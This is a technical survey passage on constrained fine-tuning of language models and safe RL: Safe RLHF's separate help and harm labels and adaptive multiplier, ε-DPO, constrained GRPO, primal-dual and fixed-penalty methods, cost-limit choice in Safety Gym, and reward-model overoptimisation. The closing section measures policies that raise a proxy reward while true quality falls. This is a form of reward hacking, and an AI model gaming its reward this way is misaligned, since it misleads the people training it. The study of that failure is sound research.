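*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which chooses β separately for each pair of responses. The method considers two nearby values, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), which are about 0.099 and 0.101 if β is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. It then estimates how clearly a policy trained with each value would separate the two responses.

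Training extra models would take far too much compute, so ε-DPO approximates them from the logits that the policy and the reference already produce for each token. For the smaller β, it moves the policy's logits slightly further from the reference's, and for the larger β, slightly closer. A pair gets the smaller β if z increases steadily as β falls, and the larger β if z increases steadily as β rises. Otherwise its β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

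An earlier method, β-DPO, adjusts β for whole batches and raises it when the policy already separates the responses by a wide margin. In ε-DPO, by contrast, pairs that get a larger β have smaller margins on average, so the method strengthens the training signal from pairs whose responses the policy does not clearly separate. Lee and colleagues argue that a wide margin does not reliably indicate a useful pair.

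On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test that compares responses, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons after a correction for length. DPO won 40.3%, β-DPO won 43.4%, and TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference model instead of β, won up to 43.5%. Without the length correction, TR-DPO won up to 47.2%, compared with 44.9% for ε-DPO. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps.

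In a separate test on dialogue data, ε-DPO performed better than TR-DPO at the same divergence. However, ε-DPO does not compare the divergence with a target when it changes β. The person training the model chooses a starting β and ε, and a larger ε made the divergence grow faster.

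## Cost constraints in language model fine-tuning

The controllers in Section 4 limit how far a language model moves from its reference, but a model can produce harmful text without moving far. A cost constraint limits harm directly. A second learned score measures how harmful each response is, and a multiplier keeps its average within a limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the Lagrangian loop of Section 2 to chatbots in this way, and the later papers in this section build on its method or argue against it.

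### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, labellers choose the better of two responses overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction more closely but a refusal is safer, so each labeller has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues collected the two judgements separately. Labellers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

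Labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Separate judgements also mean that the trade-off between the two is decided by the multiplier, under a limit that the designer sets, rather than by the labellers.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model as described in Section 1. For the cost model, rankings alone are not enough. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the differences between scores unchanged, so the rankings cannot determine what a cost of zero means, and a limit on the average cost would be arbitrary. The safety labels fix the zero point. For each pair of responses, the cost model minimises

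−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

where C₁ is the score of the more harmful response, C₂ is the score of the other, s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first term teaches the model the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero is the score of an imaginary response exactly on the boundary. Roughly speaking, a score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of an unsafe label, and a score of −3 to a 5% chance.

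Dai and colleagues argue that training needs both the rankings, which give the policy a direction for improvement, and the labels, which the loop uses to determine when the policy is safe enough. When they used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

### From every response to the average

The original aim of Safe RLHF was for every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this because training uses only a sample of responses. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average cost over prompts and responses, which allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones (Section 8 discusses the consequences). Setting the limit below zero adds a margin of safety.

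The policy trains with PPO on reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ as in Section 2. Safe RLHF also has the usual KL penalty, with a fixed coefficient β of 0.1, and here the division causes a complication. If the penalty were part of the reward alone, a multiplier of 9 would shrink it to a tenth of its size, and the policy could drift furthest from the reference just when the safety constraint was hardest to meet. The method therefore subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. The training signal becomes

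(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × log ratio

where the log ratio compares the policy's probability for the response with the reference's. The KL penalty now has the same weight, 0.05, whatever the multiplier does.

### A multiplier that slows down as it shrinks

Safe RLHF keeps a moving average of recent costs and uses it to update the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

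Here α is a step size, J_C is the average cost and d is the limit. In the original notation, J_C already includes the limit. The extra factor of λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to ln λ is λ times its derivative with respect to λ.

This factor makes the size of each correction depend heavily on the current multiplier. If α is 0.01 and the cost is 2 above the limit, an update at λ = 1 raises ln λ by 0.02 and λ by about 0.02. At λ = 0.1, the update raises ln λ by only 0.002 and λ by about 0.0002. The table compares this with ordinary dual ascent and with a logarithmic update without this factor, like the KL controller of Ziegler and colleagues in Section 4.

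| Current λ | Rise under dual ascent | Rise under a plain log update | Rise under Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.2 |

For small steps, each update changes λ by about αλ² times the violation. Equivalently, 1/λ falls by about α times the violation, which makes the long-run behaviour easy to work out.

If the cost stays 2 below the limit for 1,000 updates, 1/λ rises from 1 to about 21, so λ falls from 1 to about 0.05 and cost has less than 5% of the weight in training. If the policy then becomes harmful again, with a cost 2 above the limit, λ takes about 1,000 updates to return to 1. Ordinary dual ascent with the same step size would bring λ to zero after 50 updates, keep it there, and return it to 1 within 50 updates of the cost rising. The logarithmic update has no floor like the one in Section 3's PID rule, so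 every update with the cost below the limit lengthens the recovery. Setting a minimum value for λ would limit this delay.

When violations persist, the multiplier λ can grow so large that the reward has almost no influence on training. For example, if the cost stays 2 above the limit, λ rises from 1 to 10 in about 46 updates and passes 10,000 seven updates later.

In an actual Safe RLHF run, the cost responds to the penalty, which neither calculation accounts for. Safe RLHF also resets the multiplier to 0.5 or 1 at the start of each training round, so a long safe period in one round cannot slow the response to new prompts in the next. The delay matters more in a single long run whose prompts become harder.

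### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. In each round they generated new responses, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round, they also red-teamed the latest model, attacking it with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and added successful attacks to the training prompts.

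| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on supervised examples | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Training epochs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Red-teaming prompts | No | Yes | Yes |

The loop adjusted λ within each round, but people lowered the limit from 0 to −3 between the first and second rounds and then left it there. They also changed the weight on a separate term that trains the policy to imitate Alpaca's original supervised examples.

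Labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's responses after the third round. In head-to-head comparisons by people, the final model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the adaptive multiplier. The model also received red-teaming prompts, fresh labels and two further rounds of training, and Dai and colleagues credit the red-teaming with making later models more harmless. Each round also used the previous round's model as the reference for the KL penalty, which allowed further drift from Alpaca. Separating these effects would require a second series of three rounds with the same data and a fixed penalty weight.

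The closest evidence is a comparison with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's responses with Alpaca's. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. This supports adapting the weight, although the grid is coarse around 1 and 2, where both measures improved. The comparison also omits a fixed weight equal to the value that the adaptive multiplier settled on. Moskovitz and colleagues did test such a weight for robots, as described in Section 3.

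Updates to the multiplier also depend on the cost model's scores. In the first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy fell to 84.5% in the second round, which introduced red-teaming prompts, and was 85.9% in the third. The loop can hold the average score at −3 even when some scores are wrong.

### Combining reward and cost in GRPO

Safe RLHF uses PPO. GRPO, the alternative from Section 4 that needs no value network, calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that dividing by the standard deviation can interfere with the Lagrange multipliers.

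The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost into one score first, using the current weights, and then standardise that score within the group. The alternative is to standardise reward and cost separately and then combine them. If the separately standardised signals are the yardstick, combining first gives each signal an effective weight of

intended weight × (standard deviation of the signal / standard deviation of the combined score)

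For example, suppose the intended weights are 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for cost, and the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1. The cost is 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. If half the responses break the rule, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its share of the effective weight is 36% instead of 10%. If one response in 16 breaks the rule, the share is 21%, and if none do, the share is zero. The balance therefore changes from prompt to prompt even though the multiplier stays the same.

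Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation that divides the combined score, which rescales the reward and every other constraint. Once a cost accounts for most of the variation in a group, raising its multiplier hardly strengthens the pressure to reduce it, because the numerator and denominator grow together. A controller that enforces the constraint by raising λ then has little further effect.

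Standardising separately also has a drawback, because it changes the direction of the ordinary Lagrangian gradient. For a single group, combining first divides that gradient by one number, which changes only its length. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective. As with the rescaled gradients in Section 2, λ is no longer simply the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. The limit keeps its meaning, however, because the loop still compares it with the measured cost in its original units.

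They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on letting its battery run low. They used Roy and colleagues' normalised multipliers from Section 2. When the algorithm combined the signals before standardising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards their limits, and results varied less across five random seeds. In another test, with fixed weights, combining first nearly eliminated lava visits at a weight of 0.01, while separate standardisation reduced them gradually as the weight rose.

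The language test used grade-school mathematics problems. Unusually, it rewarded short answers and treated correctness, formatting and giving a whole number as constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, and the average length of the largest model's answers.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Tokens per answer, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
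| GRPO, combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| GRPO, standardised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined score wrote the shortest answers but got more than a quarter of them wrong. The correctness constraint was meant to prevent this failure.

A third test trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on drivable surfaces and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. On real scenes, separate standardisation had the highest overall driving score of the trained models, 0.774, against 0.743 for combining first and 0.737 for PPO with a multiplier. On harder synthetic scenes, PPO led with 0.536 to 0.516. No method reached 99% on all three constraints; with separate standardisation,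 the model stayed on drivable surfaces in 92.8% of real scenes.

These results are good evidence for standardising separately when using GRPO. They are weaker evidence for preferring GRPO to PPO, which does not have this problem and matched or beat GRPO in several comparisons, though PPO needs value networks.

### Constraints with direct preference optimisation

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces these three models to two by extending DPO, the method from Section 4 that learns from pairs of responses without a reward model.

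They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings. The resulting model, π_r, contains the reward implicitly, since β times the log of its probability ratio to the reference equals the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. The formula for the best policy in Section 1 then gives the policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost:

π(response) ∝ π_r(response) × exp(−λ × cost / β)

The constrained policy is the helpful model with high-cost responses made less likely. For example, if β is 0.1, λ is 2, and one response has a cost 0.1 higher than another, the odds of the higher-cost response over the other should be lower than under the helpful model by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

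Training runs this relationship in reverse. For any candidate policy, the change in odds relative to π_r implies a difference in cost between two responses:

cost difference = (β/λ) × [ln(π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)) − ln(π_r(y₂)/π(y₂))]

The method adjusts the policy until these implied differences best predict which responses labellers ranked as more harmful. It needs no separate cost model for this step.

Updating the multiplier λ still requires a measured cost, because rankings cannot show whether the policy is within the limit. In the theoretical version, people label each sampled response as safe or unsafe several times, and the share of unsafe labels estimates the cost. Ordinary dual ascent then updates λ, and the policy trains again. The algorithm also caps λ with the same kind of bound as in Section 2.

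Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K iterations, apart from errors due to limited data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all K iterations, not specifically to the last one.

The experiments depart from this algorithm. The main version fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. A second version starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and adapts the multiplier, but it measures cost with an open-source model from the Safe RLHF project, which loses part of the saving. It ran for only 20 steps, with λ capped at 10 and a cost limit of 1.495. (Section 6 covers the results for other limits.) As expected, the plotted multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once the cost drops below it, but 20 steps are too few to show whether λ settles or keeps swinging.

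The adaptive version scored much better than the λ = 2 model it started from, after less than an hour of extra training. The gain may not come from changing λ, because the adaptive version also had 20 more steps and a cost model to learn from. Both versions scored below the final Safe RLHF model on prompts from the Safe RLHF test set, but above it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reward and cost models used for scoring also came from the Safe RLHF project.

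### What the KL penalty does for the multiplier

In Section 1's example with two policies, fixing the multiplier at its optimal value did not single out the right mixture, but with a KL penalty it can. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two replies, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 and the other with a reward and cost of 0, and the limit on average cost is 0.2. The best policy within that limit chooses the first reply 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of choosing the first reply are exp((2 − λ)/0.1), which gives 20% only at λ = 2.14, so holding λ at that value produces the right policy.

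Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe "one-shot" methods, which use the fact that a formula gives the best policy for every λ. Such a method can search for the optimal multiplier using responses from the reference model alone, and then train the policy once. However, a neural network may be unable to reach the policy in the formula, in which case the multiplier calculated for that policy is not quite right. "Multi-shot" methods instead train the policy almost to completion for each λ, which takes a lot of computation. Safe RLHF takes only a few policy steps between changes in λ.

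Li and colleagues warn that such short steps may leave the last policy oscillating, for the reasons given in Section 3. Their illustration, like the xy example there, has no curvature, so it overstates the danger for RLHF, where the KL penalty adds curvature that damps the oscillation. A small β adds little damping, though, and makes the policy very sensitive to λ. In the example above, raising λ from 2.14 to 2.3 cuts the share of the costly reply from 20% to about 5%.

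Their remedy is an optimistic method related to ReLOAD from Section 3. It keeps a main policy and a main multiplier, along with a predicted version of each. Every iteration has two stages:

1. Starting from the main pair, it makes a trial update. The policy trains against the previous predicted multiplier, and the multiplier responds to the cost of the previous predicted policy. The results are the new predictions.
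2. It returns to the main pair and makes the real update, this time using the new predictions.

Each policy update also penalises moving away from the main policy, so the method has to optimise the policy twice per iteration.

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the solution if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over responses. With neural networks, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference policy that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. Language models give every token a positive probability, but the minimum for a response of several hundred tokens can be extremely small.

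### A fixed penalty that acts only on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for abandoning adaptive multipliers. They object that the multiplier adds another quantity to tune, that changing it makes training unstable, and that the standard guarantees hold only for an average over many policies. They propose to maximise

J − w × max(0, J_C − d)

with a fixed penalty weight w. Unlike the fixed penalties in Section 1, this one disappears when the average cost is within the limit, so the policy gains nothing from reducing cost further.

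The delivery robot example shows the advantage of this approach. With a limit of 6, the robot's objective at speed x is 10x − x² − w × max(0, 2x − 6). At w = 1, the best speed is 4 and the cost is 8, as with an ordinary penalty. At w = 2, the best speed is 3, which meets the limit exactly, and it stays at 3 for higher weights such as w = 3 or w = 30. The weight only has to be at least as high as the optimal multiplier, so there is no need to find the multiplier's exact value.

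The inequality from Section 1 extends this to any problem with a zero duality gap. A policy over the limit has a return of at most V(d) + λ*(J_C − d), so its penalised objective is at most V(d) − (w − λ*)(J_C − d). If w is greater than λ*, this bound is less than V(d), the return of the best feasible policy, which incurs no penalty. Section 2's upper bound on λ* could therefore be used to choose a safe value for w.

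Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that does not require a zero duality gap. If every reward lies between −R and R, and w is at least R/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best feasible policy. They argue that if the violation were larger than ε, the penalised objective would be below R − wε, which is at most zero, and a feasible policy would do better.

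That last step works only if the best feasible policy has an average reward of at least zero, a condition missing from the theorem. A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so its average score may well be negative. Doubling the required weight to 2R/ε fixes the proof.

The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best possible policy for the penalised objective, which is no easier to ensure for a large network than the conditions behind Lagrangian methods. Like the constraint in Safe RLHF, it applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each response. It also requires large weights. The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives scores between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, keeping the average cost within 0.01 of the limit would require a weight of 1,000, or 2,000 with the repaired proof. A weight of 30 would guarantee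 only that the average stays below about 0.83.

The experiments favour the new method. When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts, it had a win rate against Safe RLHF of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. Because the method also replaces the cost model, Pandit and colleagues tested the two changes separately on prompts from their own dataset.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe responses | Safe and helpful |
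|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raises the share of safe responses by 6.3 points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. Part of the 18.3-point gap may be due to the scale of the costs. Safe RLHF's costs have no upper bound, whereas the new scores can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5. If the adaptive run kept Safe RLHF's step size of 0.04, a violation of 0.2 at λ = 1 would raise the multiplier by less than 1% per update. A fair test would require tuning the step size for the new scores.

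Pandit and colleagues' criticism of the old cost model is also open to dispute. They argue that its ranking term can overwhelm the safety labels, and they give an example with five responses in which a safe response gets a cost of 0.1, although safe responses should have negative costs. The example counts ten comparisons but only five safety labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, however, each comparison adds two safety terms, so the number of safety terms grows with the number of comparisons. With that loss, a safe response that labellers compare only with a safer one at −0.9 gets a cost of −0.45, which is correctly negative.

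The two teams' measurements also conflict. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the old cost model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracy of at least 84% in every round. A gap this large suggests that the teams used different versions of the model or different thresholds.

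Under the fixed-penalty method, a person chooses both the weight and the limit. Pandit and colleagues tried several weights and picked one that balanced safety and helpfulness. In theory, any sufficiently high weight is equally good, but in their tests a weight of 30 made every response safe and greatly reduced helpfulness. One likely reason is that training moves in finite steps, and a step with a weight of 30 can push the cost far below the limit before the penalty switches off. For comparison, they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, which left many responses to adversarial prompts unsafe. They attribute this to unstable adaptation, but the varying weight was also never more than a third of the fixed weight. They say the right weight depends on the task and list a stable way to adapt it as future work.

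## Choosing the limit

The controllers described so far all steer towards a number that a person has picked. In the Safety Gym family, that number is often 25 regardless of the task. The same limit can hardly reduce the return in one task and remove most of it in another.

### Tightness is a slope

The optimal multiplier equals the slope of V(d), the highest return available under limit d (Section 1). A plot of V(d) against d is called the return-cost frontier, and its slope at the chosen limit measures how tight the constraint is. For the delivery robot, V(d) = 5d − d²/4. Cutting its limit from 9 to 8 lowers the highest return by 0.75, from 24.75 to 24, while cutting it from 3 to 2 lowers the highest return by five times as much, from 12.75 to 9.

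Real tasks have no such formula, so Spoor and colleagues traced the frontiers with the 2,000 fixed-multiplier runs from Section 1. Four of their eight tasks involve steering a simple robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a simulated body must run fast without exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they tested 25 multipliers from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds for each multiplier. Each run trained PPO for 35 million steps. The average return and cost over the last 5% of training gave one point on the frontier.

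The shape of the frontier between return and allowed cost differed widely across tasks. On Button, return rose roughly in proportion to the allowed cost. On Circle, the frontier was steep at low costs and nearly flat above a cost of about 20. On Hopper, it was steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The last of these shapes should not occur in theory, because the true frontier is concave (Section 1), so its slope can only fall as the limit loosens. The second steep stretch on Hopper therefore probably comes from imperfect training or from smoothing the curve. The measured frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test on Circle, SAC had a worse trade-off between return and cost than PPO.

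Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks, because they are in units of return per unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues call the speed-limited tasks more restrictive because their frontiers are steeper, but note that returns on those tasks are on a different scale. Percentage changes in return are more informative. With dual ascent, raising the limit from 25 to 400 on Walker2d increased the return by only 9%, whereas raising the limit from 10 to 25 on Goal more than tripled the return.

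*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) repeats its main experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. The original limits were 5 for three speed-limited robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. The results below are for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the true costs.

| Task | Task-specific limit | Return | Return with a limit of 20 |
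|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the limit for the running robots increased their returns by 7% or less. On Push and Button, the common limit reduced returns by 62% and 71%. Li and colleagues describe these returns as near zero and say that the methods became indistinguishable. That is a fair description of the returns, but the methods still differed in cost. A baseline that learned its costs from human-style rankings and safety labels, as Safe RLHF does, ended with costs of 28.2 on Push and 25.7 on Button, well over the limit.

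Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits, chosen from steep and flat parts of its frontier. For example, they suggest 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, and they don't suggest the customary 25 for any task.

Tracing a frontier this way takes about 5,750 processor-core hours per task, at 250 runs of about 23 core hours each. A designer without that much compute can estimate the local slope from the multiplier at the end of a single run, provided the multiplier has settled and the cost is at the limit. If the algorithm rescales gradients as in Section 2, the slope is λρ instead of λ.

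### No update rule won throughout

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: dual ascent, PID control, and a fixed value chosen from the measured frontier for each limit. They tested each method at two limits per task, again with ten seeds. This added 480 runs to the 2,000 used to measure the frontiers. Each cell in the table gives the average return, with the average cost in brackets.

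| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | Fixed λ |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | Dual ascent |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) | None |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | Dual ascent |
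| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | Dual ascent |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) | Dual ascent |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429) | 1,683 (358) | 1,713 (347) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) | Dual ascent |
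| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410) | 3,400 (382) | 4,089 (418) | Dual ascent |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) | Fixed λ |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506) | 2,727 (323) | 2,204 (377) | Dual ascent |

Dual ascent had the best compliant result in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. The best method often changed with the limit. On Button and Push, dual ascent was best at a limit of 10 and PID was best at 25, so a benchmark with a single limit could have favored either method.

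Dual ascent met the limit most reliably. Its average cost stayed within the limit in 12 cases, compared with nine each for PID and the fixed multiplier, and it never exceeded the limit by more than 11%. PID's worst result was on Goal, where its cost ended at 27.47 against a limit of 10. With a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit on Goal, although dual ascent and the fixed multiplier did so by only about half an unsafe step per episode.

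The comparison is weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains. Their proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, with no derivative term, while the step size for dual ascent was 0.035. Each violation therefore added 350 times as much to the multiplier under dual ascent as to the integral part of the PID rule. On Goal with a limit of 10, a constant violation of 17.5 would raise the integral part by only about 3.1 over a run's 1,750 multiplier updates. The multiplier started at 1, and the best fixed value for that limit was 4.67, so the run may have ended before PID could raise the multiplier far enough.

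### Leaving a safety margin

Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average cost meets it. If costs vary symmetrically between seeds and average exactly the limit of 25, half of the runs exceed it. PID on Button averaged 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds. If the spread is roughly normal, about 49% of such runs exceed the limit, and one in 20 ends above 38.

The remedy is to train with a stricter limit than the one that matters. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Their results are nevertheless enough to estimate how large the margin should be. Let d be the true limit, m the average final cost of several runs trained at d, and s the standard deviation between those runs. If the controller misses a slightly lower limit by the same amount and with the same spread, the training limit should be

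d − (m − d) − k × s

The first correction removes the controller's usual miss, and the second allows for variation between runs. Assuming a normal spread, a 95% chance that one further run complies requires a k of 1.92 after ten trial runs and 2.34 after five. Both values are higher than the familiar 1.64 because so few runs give only a rough estimate of m and s.

The lost return is approximately the margin times the slope of the frontier. The table shows this estimate for dual ascent on the four steering tasks with a true limit of 25. Each slope is that of a straight line between the results at limits of 10 and 25.

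| Task | Average cost | Standard deviation | Training limit | Estimated loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 19.9 | 7.7 | 15.2 | None |
| Goal | 25.5 | 0.6 | 23.4 | 7% |
| Button | 26.7 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 30% |
| Push | 25.4 | 2.4 | 20.1 | 26% |

Circle needs the widest margin but loses no return, because its return was no lower at a limit of 10 than at 25. Goal has a steep frontier, but its runs were so consistent that a small margin is enough. Button and Push also have steep frontiers, and their runs varied moderately, so meeting the limit lowers their return considerably. If these frontiers are concave between the two limits, a straight line between the two measured points overstates the losses.

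A controller that makes runs more consistent can therefore allow a higher return, even if its average cost is no lower. On Button at a limit of 25, PID's standard deviation was more than three times that of dual ascent. The formula would put PID's training limit at about 9. PID runs trained at a limit of 10 ended at an average cost of 15.6 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so nearly all such runs would meet a true limit of 25. Their average return was 3.8, compared with 5.4 for the runs trained at 25. PID clearly missed the lower limit by a different amount, which is a reason to check a new training limit with a few runs before relying on it.

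These margins cover only variation between runs. The costs are averages over the last 5% of training, or nearly 90 policy updates, but the deployed policy comes from just one of those updates. If the cost is still fluctuating, s should be estimated from separate tests of the final policies.

Another option is to keep the limit at 25, train several policies, and use one that passes a test. If half of all runs comply, the chance that none of five does is about 3%. This takes more computation but avoids giving up return. The test needs enough new episodes, because the policy with the lowest measured cost may have been lucky in the episodes used to measure it.

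Setting the training limit below the true limit does not easily make up for a poor cost measurement. On Goal, the baseline with learned costs had ended at a true cost of 27 under a limit of 20. Li and colleagues also tried training it with limits of 18, 15 and 10. These stricter limits lowered the true cost, but the trade-off between cost and return was worse than with Li and colleagues' own method, which changes how the cost model learns. They also point out that outside a simulator, people may not know the true limit as a number, because it is only implicit in their judgements of what is safe.

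### How far to let a language model move

Choosing a KL target depends on how far the policy can move from the reference before a higher reward-model score stops meaning better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they trained a policy to maximize a smaller model's score and tracked the policy's gold score.

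The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, this formula fits the gold score's gain under reinforcement learning:

gain = D(a − b ln D)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The derivative is a − b ln D − b, which is zero at

D = exp(a/b − 1), or KL = exp(2(a/b − 1))

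If a/b is 2, the best D is e, and the best divergence is e², or about 7.4 nats. The answer is very sensitive to the ratio:

| a/b | Best KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 nats |
| 2 | 7.4 nats |
| 2.5 | 20 nats |
| 3 | 55 nats |

A moderate error in the target loses little of the gain. Let u be the square root of the ratio of the actual divergence to the best one. Substituting D = u × exp(a/b − 1) into the formula gives a gain of u(1 − ln u) times the largest possible gain, whatever a and b are. This is 95% at half the best divergence and 92% at twice the best. The difference between undershooting and overshooting grows with larger errors. A quarter of the best divergence still gives 85% of the largest gain, but four times the best gives only 61%, and at about 7.4 times the best no gain remains. It is therefore safer to guess low when the best target is uncertain.

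Nobody knows a and b in advance. Estimating them requires true quality scores at several divergences, and outside a synthetic experiment those scores must come from people. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, which would not carry over to another reward model. In their experiments, b fell as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed, so larger reward models supported larger divergences. More training data also helped, but the effect followed no clear pattern, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

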